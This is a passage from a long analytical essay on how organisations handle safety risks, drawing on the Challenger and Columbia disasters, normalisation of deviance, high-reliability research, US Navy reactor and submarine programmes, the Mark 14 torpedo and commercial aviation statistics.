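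A second teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers, most prominently Roger Boisjoly, argued that cold rubber would be too slow to follow the joint as it opened. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest previous launch, after which they had found the worst leak of hot gas past a primary ring. But some gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and Mulloy did not think the data showed a connection with temperature. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation, although engineers still objected. According to Teitel, the temperature on the launch pad the next morning was 36°F (2°C).

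The engineers had better evidence than they showed that night. The Rogers Commission later plotted the damage against temperature twice. The first plot included only flights with damaged O-rings and showed no clear pattern. The second added the undamaged flights and showed that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage to these joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

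Past success was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. Twenty-four flights without a disaster can rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight, even if the weather was always similar to that of this launch, and none of those flights had been in weather this cold.

### Vaughan's explanation

A simple account of the Challenger disaster is that managers knew the danger and risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. The Commission's view was close to this. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

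The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of studying the programme's documents. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. They had documented the damage, analysed it and accepted it through official procedures, which included the waivers. A calculating manager would also have had little reason to gamble, because an explosion would disrupt the schedule far more than a day's delay.

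Her alternative was the *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it. Nobody expects the first burnt ring. Engineers study it and find a reason to believe the next flight is safe, and the flight succeeds. The next burnt ring is then familiar, and a slightly worse one seems like a small step. Sedlar and colleagues quote a booster manager who explained that because everyone expected some erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

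Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan. He told the Commission that bench tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances, meaning conditions they had already experienced. So although Boisjoly argued hardest against the launch, he had accepted earlier flights with damaged rings. The engineers and managers disagreed that night about whether the cold took them outside the conditions they knew, but both groups had come to treat some damage as familiar.

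Vaughan's second idea, *structural secrecy*, is that an organisation's divisions and layers can keep people from understanding a risk even if nobody is trying to hide it. Before each flight, contractors certified their own parts, and three further levels of management then reviewed the certificates. The reviews for Challenger's last flight produced several inches of paper with no mention of the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found that he had not conveyed how serious the concern was. Reviewers at every level had the formal power to say no, but the upper levels could judge only what the lower ones sent them, so they added little protection against a fault that the lower levels had learned to accept.

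Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better than the evening before it. Reinartz knew about the concern and chose not to pass it on, which is hard to blame on the structure. Managers also told the engineers that they needed evidence that the cold would cause a failure, although in a readiness review those who wanted to fly should have had to show that it was safe. People can sincerely believe a risk is acceptable and still come to believe it more quickly when a delay would be embarrassing.

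The concept is also much easier to apply after an accident. An engineer who had read Vaughan in 1985 would have known to distrust familiar anomalies, but would not have known which of the problems behind the Shuttle's thousands of waivers would destroy it.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after the Challenger accident, and no booster joint caused another loss in the remaining 110 shuttle missions. NASA had learned the technical lesson, but Columbia's last flight tested whether it had learned anything more general.

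The Shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, and pieces of it sometimes broke off during launch. The original requirements did not allow this, just as the booster's designers had not expected gas to reach the O-rings. But Sedlar and colleagues report that foam had come off on at least 30 missions before the Columbia disaster. They also report that months before the disaster, NASA had downgraded a loss of foam from an "in-flight anomaly" to a less urgent "action item". In January 2003 a piece of foam knocked a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February hot gas entered the hole as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

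As with Challenger, the fault was known and had become routine, and concerned engineers had to show that something was wrong before managers would act. There was also production pressure, meaning that schedule and cost discouraged spending time on safety. Before the accident, managers were saying that safety came first, but according to Leveson and colleagues, NASA at the time gave its Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

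Sedlar and colleagues also cite research by Dillon and others, which found that the number of anomalies NASA staff reported per mission declined over time before each disaster. The researchers think people probably stopped reporting familiar problems. They may well be right, but reports would also fall if engineers were fixing the problems, so the trend alone can't show that an organisation is becoming less safe.

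Two accidents in one agency are a small sample, but they suggest that an organisation can fix the fault that caused a disaster, and maintain that fix for decades, without changing how it treats the next fault.

### Cost, workload and the boundary of safe work

Vaughan explained how people stop seeing a risk. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a simpler explanation of disasters, in which nobody has to misjudge anything. He pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the work costs too much, the staff can't keep up if it takes too much effort, and there is an accident if it becomes too careless.

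Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid an excessive workload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of what is safe. No opposing pressure is as steady, because people notice money and tiredness every day but can't see the safety boundary until someone crosses it. A safety campaign may move the work back for a while, but the pressures to save money and effort continue after it ends.

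Backup systems make the third boundary harder to see. Suppose a ferry will leave with its doors open only if two people both forget to check them, and each independently forgets once in 1,000 sailings. Both will forget once in a million sailings. If one of them is too busy and stops checking, the rate rises to once in 1,000. But a ferry that sails once a day still has an even chance of going almost two years without an incident, so the crew will probably conclude that the second check was unnecessary.

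Rasmussen's own example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. As Leveson and colleagues describe his analysis, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation without knowing how their choices would combine. Each decision could be reasonable given what that person knew. Requiring every department to do its own job well would not have prevented the accident.

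Breaking the rules can also be reasonable. Dulac and colleagues cite studies in which nuclear plant operators repeatedly modified their written instructions, and these violations seemed quite rational given the operators' workload and the time they had. This makes it hard to use rule-breaking as a sign of danger, because shortcuts are part of normal work if staff can't do the job on time without them.

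Rasmussen's model is more a picture than a theory, since nobody can measure how far a particular crew is from the boundary, but it does suggest a practical test. If he is right, telling people to be careful should work only temporarily, while the effects should last if managers change the timetable or make the danger visible, for example with a light on the bridge that shows whether the doors are closed.

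Sedlar and colleagues looked for evidence on normalised deviance outside NASA. They searched four databases and found 33 suitable papers, of which 14 concerned health care, nine the energy and process industries, and ten other fields such as aviation, rail and firefighting. The examples are varied:

- Anaesthesia staff sometimes disconnected a patient's monitors before the patient was fully awake, to free the operating room sooner.
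- On some railway routes, drivers passed caution signals so continuously that they stopped treating them as warnings.
- Experienced pilots grew used to bad weather and took more risks in it than less experienced ones.
- New safety equipment encouraged some workers to take shortcuts, because they thought it had solved the problem.

Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health-care papers. The loss of a sense of danger came up in only three of those papers, but in eight of the nine on energy and process industries. If the difference is real, a hospital might gain more from reducing workloads than from reminding staff about risks. But it may only show that doctors and chemical engineers write about accidents differently.

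The review by Sedlar and colleagues is weak evidence that normalisation causes accidents. About two-thirds of the papers it covered used no new data, and many were essays. Only one person sorted the material into themes, and the team did not rate the quality of the papers. They also searched for papers that used terms such as "normalization of deviance", so they were unlikely to find accidents that the idea doesn't explain. They acknowledge most of these limits and describe their model as preliminary and untested.

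Heimann's paper suggests that careful organisations become less careful partly because they have few accidents. A new organisation is usually afraid of approving something dangerous, so it sets strict standards and has few accidents. The standards then look wasteful, and managers begin to worry more about delaying things that are safe. They relax the standards until there is a disaster, and the cycle starts again.

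### The reply from high-reliability research

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to have escaped these problems. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

A carrier launches and lands aircraft on a short, crowded deck. Most of its crew are around 20 and soon move on to other jobs. The researchers found a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. At least three people, supervised by an officer, controlled the setting of the gear that catches the aircraft. Anyone who noticed a problem, whatever their rank, had to deal with it until it was solved or someone better able to solve it took over. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered behind a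 busy controller to watch for anything the controller had missed. At Diablo Canyon, staff kept revising their written procedures because they assumed that nobody had foreseen everything.

These observations were a possible answer to Perrow's argument about control. The crew followed orders in ordinary conditions, but in urgent ones they let the person with the relevant knowledge decide. Long training meant that people acting on their own would still act in similar ways. An organisation could therefore be centralised at some moments and decentralised at others, with the same staff.

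Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of notes on the field, includes a summary of their five habits:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, not as proof that the safeguards worked.
- Reluctance to simplify. They distrust labels that make a new problem look like an old one.
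- Sensitivity to operations. They pay attention to what is actually happening, even if it differs from the plan.
- Commitment to resilience. They train for surprises and keep some people and resources free to deal with them.
- Deference to expertise. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

NASA's decisions before the Challenger and Columbia disasters went against most of the habits on this list. Before Challenger, managers took the O-rings' survival as evidence of a safety margin, and on the eve of the launch, executives took over the launch decision from the engineers. Before Columbia, managers classified known glitches as "in-family", which made them seem less important. The habits would probably have helped in both cases if NASA had really practised them.

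### Were these organisations reliable because of their habits?

The researchers studied only organisations with good safety records, so they could not tell whether organisations that later had disasters shared the same habits. Before Challenger, NASA might well have appeared to have one of these habits, "preoccupation with failure". Its top managers regularly encouraged staff to report new problems before a launch, and on the afternoon of 27 January they asked everyone on the mission management team to call if a problem arose.

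Leveson and colleagues argue that the organisations in the Berkeley cases also faced easier problems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector affects another, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. If this is right, the Berkeley cases don't refute Perrow, because they avoid the combination of complexity and tight coupling that he warned against.

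The sailor's right to stop a landing depends on the same slack. Stopping a landing is almost always safe on a carrier because there is usually little other traffic around it, and sailors can use their authority only to stop landings. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has caused near misses. The pilot can't see the whole situation, so the airport has to solve the problem through its procedures or its runways. Giving people on the spot the power to stop work is therefore a good rule wherever stopping is safe. Elsewhere they need much more information to use that power well.

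The organisations studied also had unusually little conflict between safety and their other goals. Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and a peacetime navy can wait, but a chemical company has to produce chemicals. Telling it to put safety first is not much help, because its managers need to know how much risk to accept for a given output.

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* adds that in all the classic cases, staff repeat roughly the same tasks and usually find out soon if they have made a mistake. The objection is a good one, though it comes from someone who had spent about ten hours on the subject. A deck crew sees within seconds whether an aircraft has caught the wire, whereas the faulty joint that Marshall's engineers identified in 1977 took nine years to destroy a Shuttle. The same notes suggest studying how the navy gets new aircraft that mostly work, which would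 be closer to the situation of a company that designs something new.

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow and the Berkeley school oversimplify in similar ways. Both sides, in their view, assume that accidents begin when a component or a person fails, although the Mars Polar Lander crashed with every part working as specified. Both also concentrate on redundancy, which gives little protection against design errors. The two sides also have no agreed way to settle their dispute. A crash seems to support Perrow and fewer crashes seem to support the Berkeley group, while a near miss can support either, because it can be read as a lucky escape or as a defence that worked. Leveson and colleagues propose looking at how a particular system is designed and controlled, and at which hazards it involves, before predicting its safety. This is more useful to an engineer, but it means giving up hope of a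 short list of habits that would make any organisation reliable.

### Hospitals that copied the habits

The best test would be to teach the habits to organisations that lack them. Hospitals have tried this the most. They are also a demanding case because they are both complex and tightly coupled, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book for people who work on patient safety.

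The most impressive result in the notes *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* comes from one hospital programme, where the number of "serious safety events" fell to zero over nine years. The programme defined such an event as a departure from the standard of care that reached the patient and caused more than minor or minimal temporary harm. The notes express doubt that the true number was zero.

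The hospital counted its own events from staff reports, so a lower number doesn't prove that staff harmed fewer patients. They may have reported less or changed what they counted as "serious". Nurses and other staff learned how to file a report, but doctors had no formal training and usually told a nurse, who might file one for them. A specialist then decided whether to investigate. A hospital that publicly aims for zero also gives everyone involved a reason to classify a doubtful case as minor. Sedlar and colleagues describe another hospital where the reporting system was so awkward and slow that common problems went unreported and became part of everyday practice.

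Even an accurate count would not show that the habits were responsible. The programme combined many changes, and without a similar hospital for comparison, nobody can know what better drugs, equipment or staffing would have achieved anyway. Successful programmes are also more likely to publish their results. A hospital that averages three serious events a year has about a 5% chance of having none in a given year, so about five in a hundred such hospitals would have a perfect year by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a steady decline over nine years, but a gradual change in reporting could.

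Results across health care are less encouraging. *Safety III*, which argues for a systems approach instead of high-reliability practices, says that progress against preventable harm has been relatively limited outside a few targeted areas since a well-known 1999 report drew attention to the problem. That doesn't prove that the practices fail, since many hospitals may never have adopted them properly. A fair trial would introduce them at randomly chosen hospitals first and at the others later. Outside reviewers who did not know which hospitals had started would count the harm from patients' records.

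## What do armies show?

The best practical way to study safety practices in navies is to compare programmes within one service, where recruits, pay and promotion rules are much the same. Assigning practices at random would be better, but nobody will do that with navies, as one could with hospitals. The United States Navy suits such a comparison well because its results vary widely. It has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident. But it entered the Second World War with a torpedo that often failed to explode, and in 2017 two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships within ten weeks.

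### The naval reactor programme

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded the office now called Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. The law makes this office responsible for everything to do with the Navy's reactors, from research and design through operation and repair to disposal (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). When Rickover began, the Navy ran the ships but a civilian commission controlled nuclear research, so he arranged to have authority in both. His successors still hold posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy.

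*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, given to Congress after the loss of Columbia, describes the office when Bowman was its director. Its headquarters had only about 380 people, and about 50 people there and in the field reported directly to him. Most engineers joined straight from college, and many stayed for their whole careers, so an engineer who designed a component could be responsible for it several years later, when it was at sea.

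The director serves an eight-year term, though one recent director left after three. The director also chooses the officers. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told the Senate that he interviews hundreds of candidates himself, as Rickover did. New operators spend about six months in classrooms and another six training on a working reactor before they first go to sea.

Technical authority lies outside the chain of command that sends the ships on missions. A fleet commander decides where a submarine goes, but Naval Reactors sets the rules for its reactor, and the captain must report regularly to the director about the propulsion plant. According to Bowman, his staff worked out which solutions were technically acceptable before considering cost and schedule, and when staff members disagreed, they presented both sides to him. Bowman is describing his own office as director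 and his account may well be flattering, but the director's long term and double appointment are set by law.

The designs are conservative too. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in its second nuclear submarine, then used pressurised water in every later ship. Its reactors adjust to changes in power without immediate action from the operators, which in Perrow's terms makes the coupling looser. Engineers in Idaho also examine used reactor cores and compare their condition with the designers' predictions, which tests the models as well as the hardware.

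By December 2024 the Navy's reactor programme was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a later Navy text in The Canadian Record, puts the total above 7,700. That much operation without an accident rules out rates above about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, or one every 26 years for a fleet of this size. American power stations have had one major core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. A navy with the same underlying rate would have had about a one in five chance of avoiding such an accident. So the Navy's record is excellent, but it doesn't prove that naval reactors are safer than civilian ones. Military discipline alone probably doesn't explain the record, since the Army had a much smaller reactor programme and a power surge in its SL-1 reactor in Idaho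 killed three men in 1961.

Most of the published evidence comes from the programme itself. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that in every year since 1971, all the ships and bases together have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on half an acre. The Environmental Protection Agency's surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's, which makes this claim stronger than most. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) reports that near misses at the programme's laboratories and training sites trended downward over nearly 20 years. This trend is harder to interpret because, as with NASA's anomaly reports,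 staff may have reported less.

The programme is also expensive. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors for the 2026 fiscal year, or about $24 million per reactor, and the Navy pays for other parts of the work. The programme handles disposal least well. ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026) reports that an estimated $6.5 billion of clean-up remains at the programme's four sites. People seldom have as urgent a reason to deal with an old building on land as with a faulty reactor at sea.

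### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, with 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction, in which a pipe joint failed and water flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

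Bowman's claim that the Navy had never had a reactor accident includes Thresher, because the reactor itself did no harm. But the reactor's safe shutdown left the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface.

The Navy had evidence of the danger before the dive. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors used ultrasound, then a new technique, to test 145 of about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints. They had been told to test only as many as they could without delaying the ship. Of those tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

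The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, within two months. Its only purposes are to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. This narrow scope lets engineers mark exactly which pipes, valves and structures SUBSAFE covers, and probably makes it practical to be very strict about them.

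However well a covered part is made, the Navy will certify it only with *objective quality evidence*, such as weld records, test results and the signatures of the people who did the work. Some records trace the metal back to the mine, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme.

Three separate offices decide whether a submarine is ready. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule as well as compliance. The technical authority sets the engineering requirements and approves any exceptions, and the safety office runs the audits. Each can stop the certification until its concern is resolved, so they work like Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers in series. Because their jobs differ, they should be less likely to miss the same things. Auditors inspect each submarine after construction or a major overhaul, and periodically inspect the shipyards, engineering offices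 and headquarters.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. (The U.S. Naval Institute ends its count of the earlier losses in "early 1963", so it is unclear whether the 16 include Thresher.) At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 since 1963.

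Luck can't explain a difference that large, but SUBSAFE may explain only part of it. The submarines of the 1920s were primitive, and losses had already slowed before 1963. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost USS Cochino after a battery fire, USS Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. Only Thresher sank from the kind of fault that SUBSAFE targets. If such faults had kept sinking one submarine every 18 years, the chance of no such losses in the next 63 years would have been about 3%. This is fairly good evidence that something improved, though the old rate is based on a single loss.

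USS San Francisco's accident in 2005 supports the part of SUBSAFE that concerns recovery. The submarine hit an undersea mountain at high speed and one sailor died, but the badly damaged vessel surfaced and returned to port. The programme's narrow scope also has a drawback, because it excludes fire. A shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami in 2012, and the Navy scrapped the submarine rather than repair it. The Navy does not include Miami in its list of lost submarines.

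SUBSAFE did not prevent complacency. In the mid-1980s, after a series of incidents and poor audits, senior engineers reviewed the programme and found that people had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. NASA's staff were becoming used to damaged O-rings at about the same time. But the Navy, which had set up an independent office to check compliance in 1985, corrected the problem before it lost a certified submarine. It also benefited from NASA's accident, because the Challenger disaster made the review more urgent.

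### The Mark 14 torpedo

Between the world wars, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance developed the Mark 14 torpedo and built it at its own station in Newport, Rhode Island. A secret exploder was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and detonate the torpedo under the keel, where it would do the most damage. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and money was short. According to Clay Blair's history of the American submarine war, *Silent Victory* (1975), the bureau had tested the exploder with live warheads only in 1926, when it fired two torpedoes at an old submarine and one failed to explode.

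Soon after America entered the war in December 1941, submarine captains began to report torpedoes that passed under ships, exploded too early or hit without exploding. The Mark 14 had three separate faults:

- It ran about ten feet too deep. The bureau had tested it with practice heads that were lighter than the real warhead, and had put the depth sensor where flowing water distorted its readings.
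- The magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, partly because the Earth's magnetic field differs between Rhode Island and the Pacific.
- The contact exploder, which was supposed to work when the torpedo hit a ship, tended to jam in a square hit. The best-aimed shots were therefore the most likely to fail.

Each fault made the others harder to find. A torpedo that ran too deep missed the hull, so nobody learned that the contact exploder was faulty. It might also pass too far below the ship for the magnetic exploder to work, so the crew could not tell which part had failed. Suppose each of the three faults independently spoils half of all shots. Then one shot in eight succeeds, and fixing one fault raises this only to one in four, so a captain who had made the right repair would still see most of his torpedoes fail.

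The bureau blamed the crews' aim and maintenance. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and measured the depth of the holes. The bureau disputed his method but admitted the fault in August. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic exploder in June 1943. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop it, kept it in use on submarines based in Australia for several more months.

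In July 1943 USS Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker, and most of them hit without exploding. Her captain took his one remaining torpedo back for examination. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. About seven in ten of the warheads failed when they landed squarely. Pearl Harbor's workshops made a better firing pin, and submarines began carrying repaired torpedoes in the autumn of 1943, almost two years after the United States entered the war.

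A small budget helps to explain the lack of tests in the 1930s, but not the slow repair, because the decisive experiments needed only a net, a cliff and a crane.

### The destroyer collisions and the Black Hawk shootdown

A design fault caused the torpedo failures. In 2017 the Navy's destroyers worked, but some of their crews were not ready to operate them. USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan on 17 June, killing seven sailors, and USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August, killing ten.

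On the McCain, the captain ordered the crew to divide the steering and engine controls between two sailors. Using a touch-screen system, the crew mistakenly transferred both. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the ship turned across the tanker's path. Several people on watch had come from another ship with different controls.

Both destroyers were based in Japan, where the fleet had more missions than its ships could easily carry out. Auditors told Congress later in 2017 that 37% of the training certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based there had expired by June, up from 7% in early 2015. The ships sailed anyway, with paperwork explaining how their commanders would manage the risk.

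The destroyers sailed with expired certificates, but the Navy does not allow this for attack submarines. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, reports that these submarines must stay at the pier once they lose their certification for normal operations, even though the Navy wants 80% of them to be available by 2027. The comparison is imperfect because the submarine certificate concerns the condition of the vessel, while the destroyer certificates concerned the crew.

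Training differed as well. In 2003, when Bowman described his long courses to Congress, the Navy stopped sending new surface-ship officers to a months-long classroom course and gave them computer discs to study at sea. It later reversed this decision. Ship-handling is harder to test than reactor theory, but the discs were probably not as good as the classroom course.

In the other failure of operation, on 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An American radar aircraft was controlling the area at the time. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer, attributed the shootdown to *practical drift*, the slow movement of everyday practice away from written procedure.

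The written rules required fighters to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. In practice, the helicopters often went in first. They also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used the wrong identification code for the zone. Each habit suited the unit that had it, and for nearly three years none did any harm, because the helicopter and fighter crews rarely had to deal with each other. When they met that morning, the fighter pilots assumed everyone else was following the original rules, so they did not expect friendly aircraft ahead of them. They mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters of a Soviet design.

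Practical drift differs from the normalisation of deviance in that there may be no warning sign to explain away. Neither unit had anything like a burnt O-ring. Regular audits like SUBSAFE's could catch such drift by comparing practice with the rules, but the auditors would have to look at both units, since an inspector who saw only the helicopter unit might have found its habits sensible.

### Sagan's test of the two theories

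In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the more hopeful high-reliability school. He chose a case that should have favoured the high-reliability school, because the commands that handled the weapons had money, strict discipline and many backups, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. If dangerous incidents of the kind Perrow described were common even there, that would support his theory.

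Sagan found many of them in declassified records, several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already heading for the runway when an officer drove out and stopped them.

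Another incident involved the backup for a missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in a Soviet attack.

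Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide, although the overall record was better than a pessimist would expect. Both sides could cite these near misses, since the officer did stop the fighters at Volk Field, but Sagan's evidence about learning is harder to dismiss. High-reliability organisations are supposed to study their near misses, but he found that officers often hid them, described them as successes or blamed a junior operator. Secrecy made this easier, because people in other units were not allowed to know about the problems. His search of the archives can't show how often units did learn, since problems that people fixed quietly leave fewer records.

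### Which differences explain the results?

| Case | Who could stop the work | How faults came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | A director outside the fleet's chain of command | Constant use, captains' reports, examination of used cores | No reactor accident in over 7,600 reactor-years |
| SUBSAFE | Any of three separate offices | Tests, records and audits | No certified submarine lost at sea |
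| Mark 14 torpedo | The bureau that designed it | Use in battle | Almost two years to repair |
| Destroyers in 2017 | Commanders who needed the ships | Expired certifications | Two collisions, 17 deaths |

Neither broad responsibility nor narrow scope separates the successes from the failures. The Bureau of Ordnance, which failed, designed its torpedoes, built them and judged the complaints about them, much as Naval Reactors does. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors both succeeded, though SUBSAFE is narrow and Naval Reactors covers everything from research to disposal. A narrow scope probably makes strict rules easier to maintain, but the Bureau of Ordnance's work on torpedoes was narrow too.

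Secrecy explains more, but its effect depends on who is denied the information. Naval reactor designs are secret, yet the people who operate the reactors spend a year learning how they work. The bureau kept its magnetic exploder so secret that most crews, who were the people most likely to notice a fault, had little chance to train with it before the war.

Independent technical authority seems necessary, but it can also do harm. The bureau used its independence from the submarine captains to reject their reports for months. Naval Reactors has equal or greater power over its engineering, but its director routinely hears from the captains and goes to sea on new ships, as Houston did when he led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025. The destroyer commanders could see that the certifications had expired, but no technical office had the power to keep the ships in port. The most plausible explanation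 for the Navy's good results is therefore an authority that can refuse to let a ship sail and must also face regular evidence from the people who use its equipment.

A separate safety department is apparently optional. Bowman and Sullivan both testified at a hearing in October 2003. Bowman said safety should not belong to a segregated department that imposes its views on everyone else, whereas Sullivan's programme relied on an independent safety office. Their practices differed less than this suggests, because Bowman kept a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that his staff were not "normalizing" threats.

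Four cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most, because the cases differ in more than four ways. The two successes are not fully independent, since they involve many of the same submarines and crews. The torpedo dates from a different era, when the navy was poorer. Reactors also run all day, while peacetime crews never fired a live torpedo at an enemy. Famous cases also leave out any office that was built like Naval Reactors but did badly. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that singling out one element of his programme as the key would not work, because each depended on the others. If he was right, copying only his interviews or his long terms might achieve very little.

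Comparing electronic steering systems may be more useful. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy introduced a safety programme for the computerised controls of its newer submarines without waiting for an accident, because engineers had noticed that the risks resembled those in aircraft. The McCain, a destroyer, also had computerised steering. If the Navy published steering faults per thousand hours at sea for both kinds of vessel, outsiders could compare similar technology under different rules in the same years.

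## What do corporations show?

Commercial aviation has become extremely safe, even though Boeing and Airbus compete for orders and hundreds of airlines compete for passengers. Unlike a navy, which can keep a submarine at the pier until it is fit to sail, an airline loses money every day it grounds its aircraft, and so does a manufacturer that stops its production line.

### The airline record

MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the chance that a passenger boarding a flight will die in an accident or a deliberate attack.

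| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

At the last of these rates, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 37,500 years, on average, before dying on one.

The rate of fatal accidents, which counts each crash once however many people die, has fallen too. IATA puts it at one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Single years vary more. According to ICAO, the rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures between 2024 and 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 67% of the 2025 deaths to the Air India crash. There was about one death per 13 million passengers that year, and without that crash there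 would have been one per 39 million.

### Why flying became safer

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) makes the case for better design. It sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and warnings of nearby terrain. The fourth, from 1988, brought fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry out the pilots' commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. Over the ten years to 2025, fourth-generation jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for third-generation jets.

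Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of the fourth-generation flights in 2025. Newer jets also tend to belong to richer airlines, which may train their crews better. A breakdown by type of accident is more convincing. Fourth-generation jets have had 91% fewer fatal losses of control per flight than third-generation jets, but only 60% fewer fatal accidents in which the aircraft left the runway. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, only 18% of the world's fleet had its system for preventing runway overruns by 2025, so that system can't explain much of the 60%. If the 60% came mainly from better crews, brakes and airports, and these helped equally with loss of control, the new flight controls cut losses of control by a further factor of about four. This rough estimate suggests that design made a real difference.

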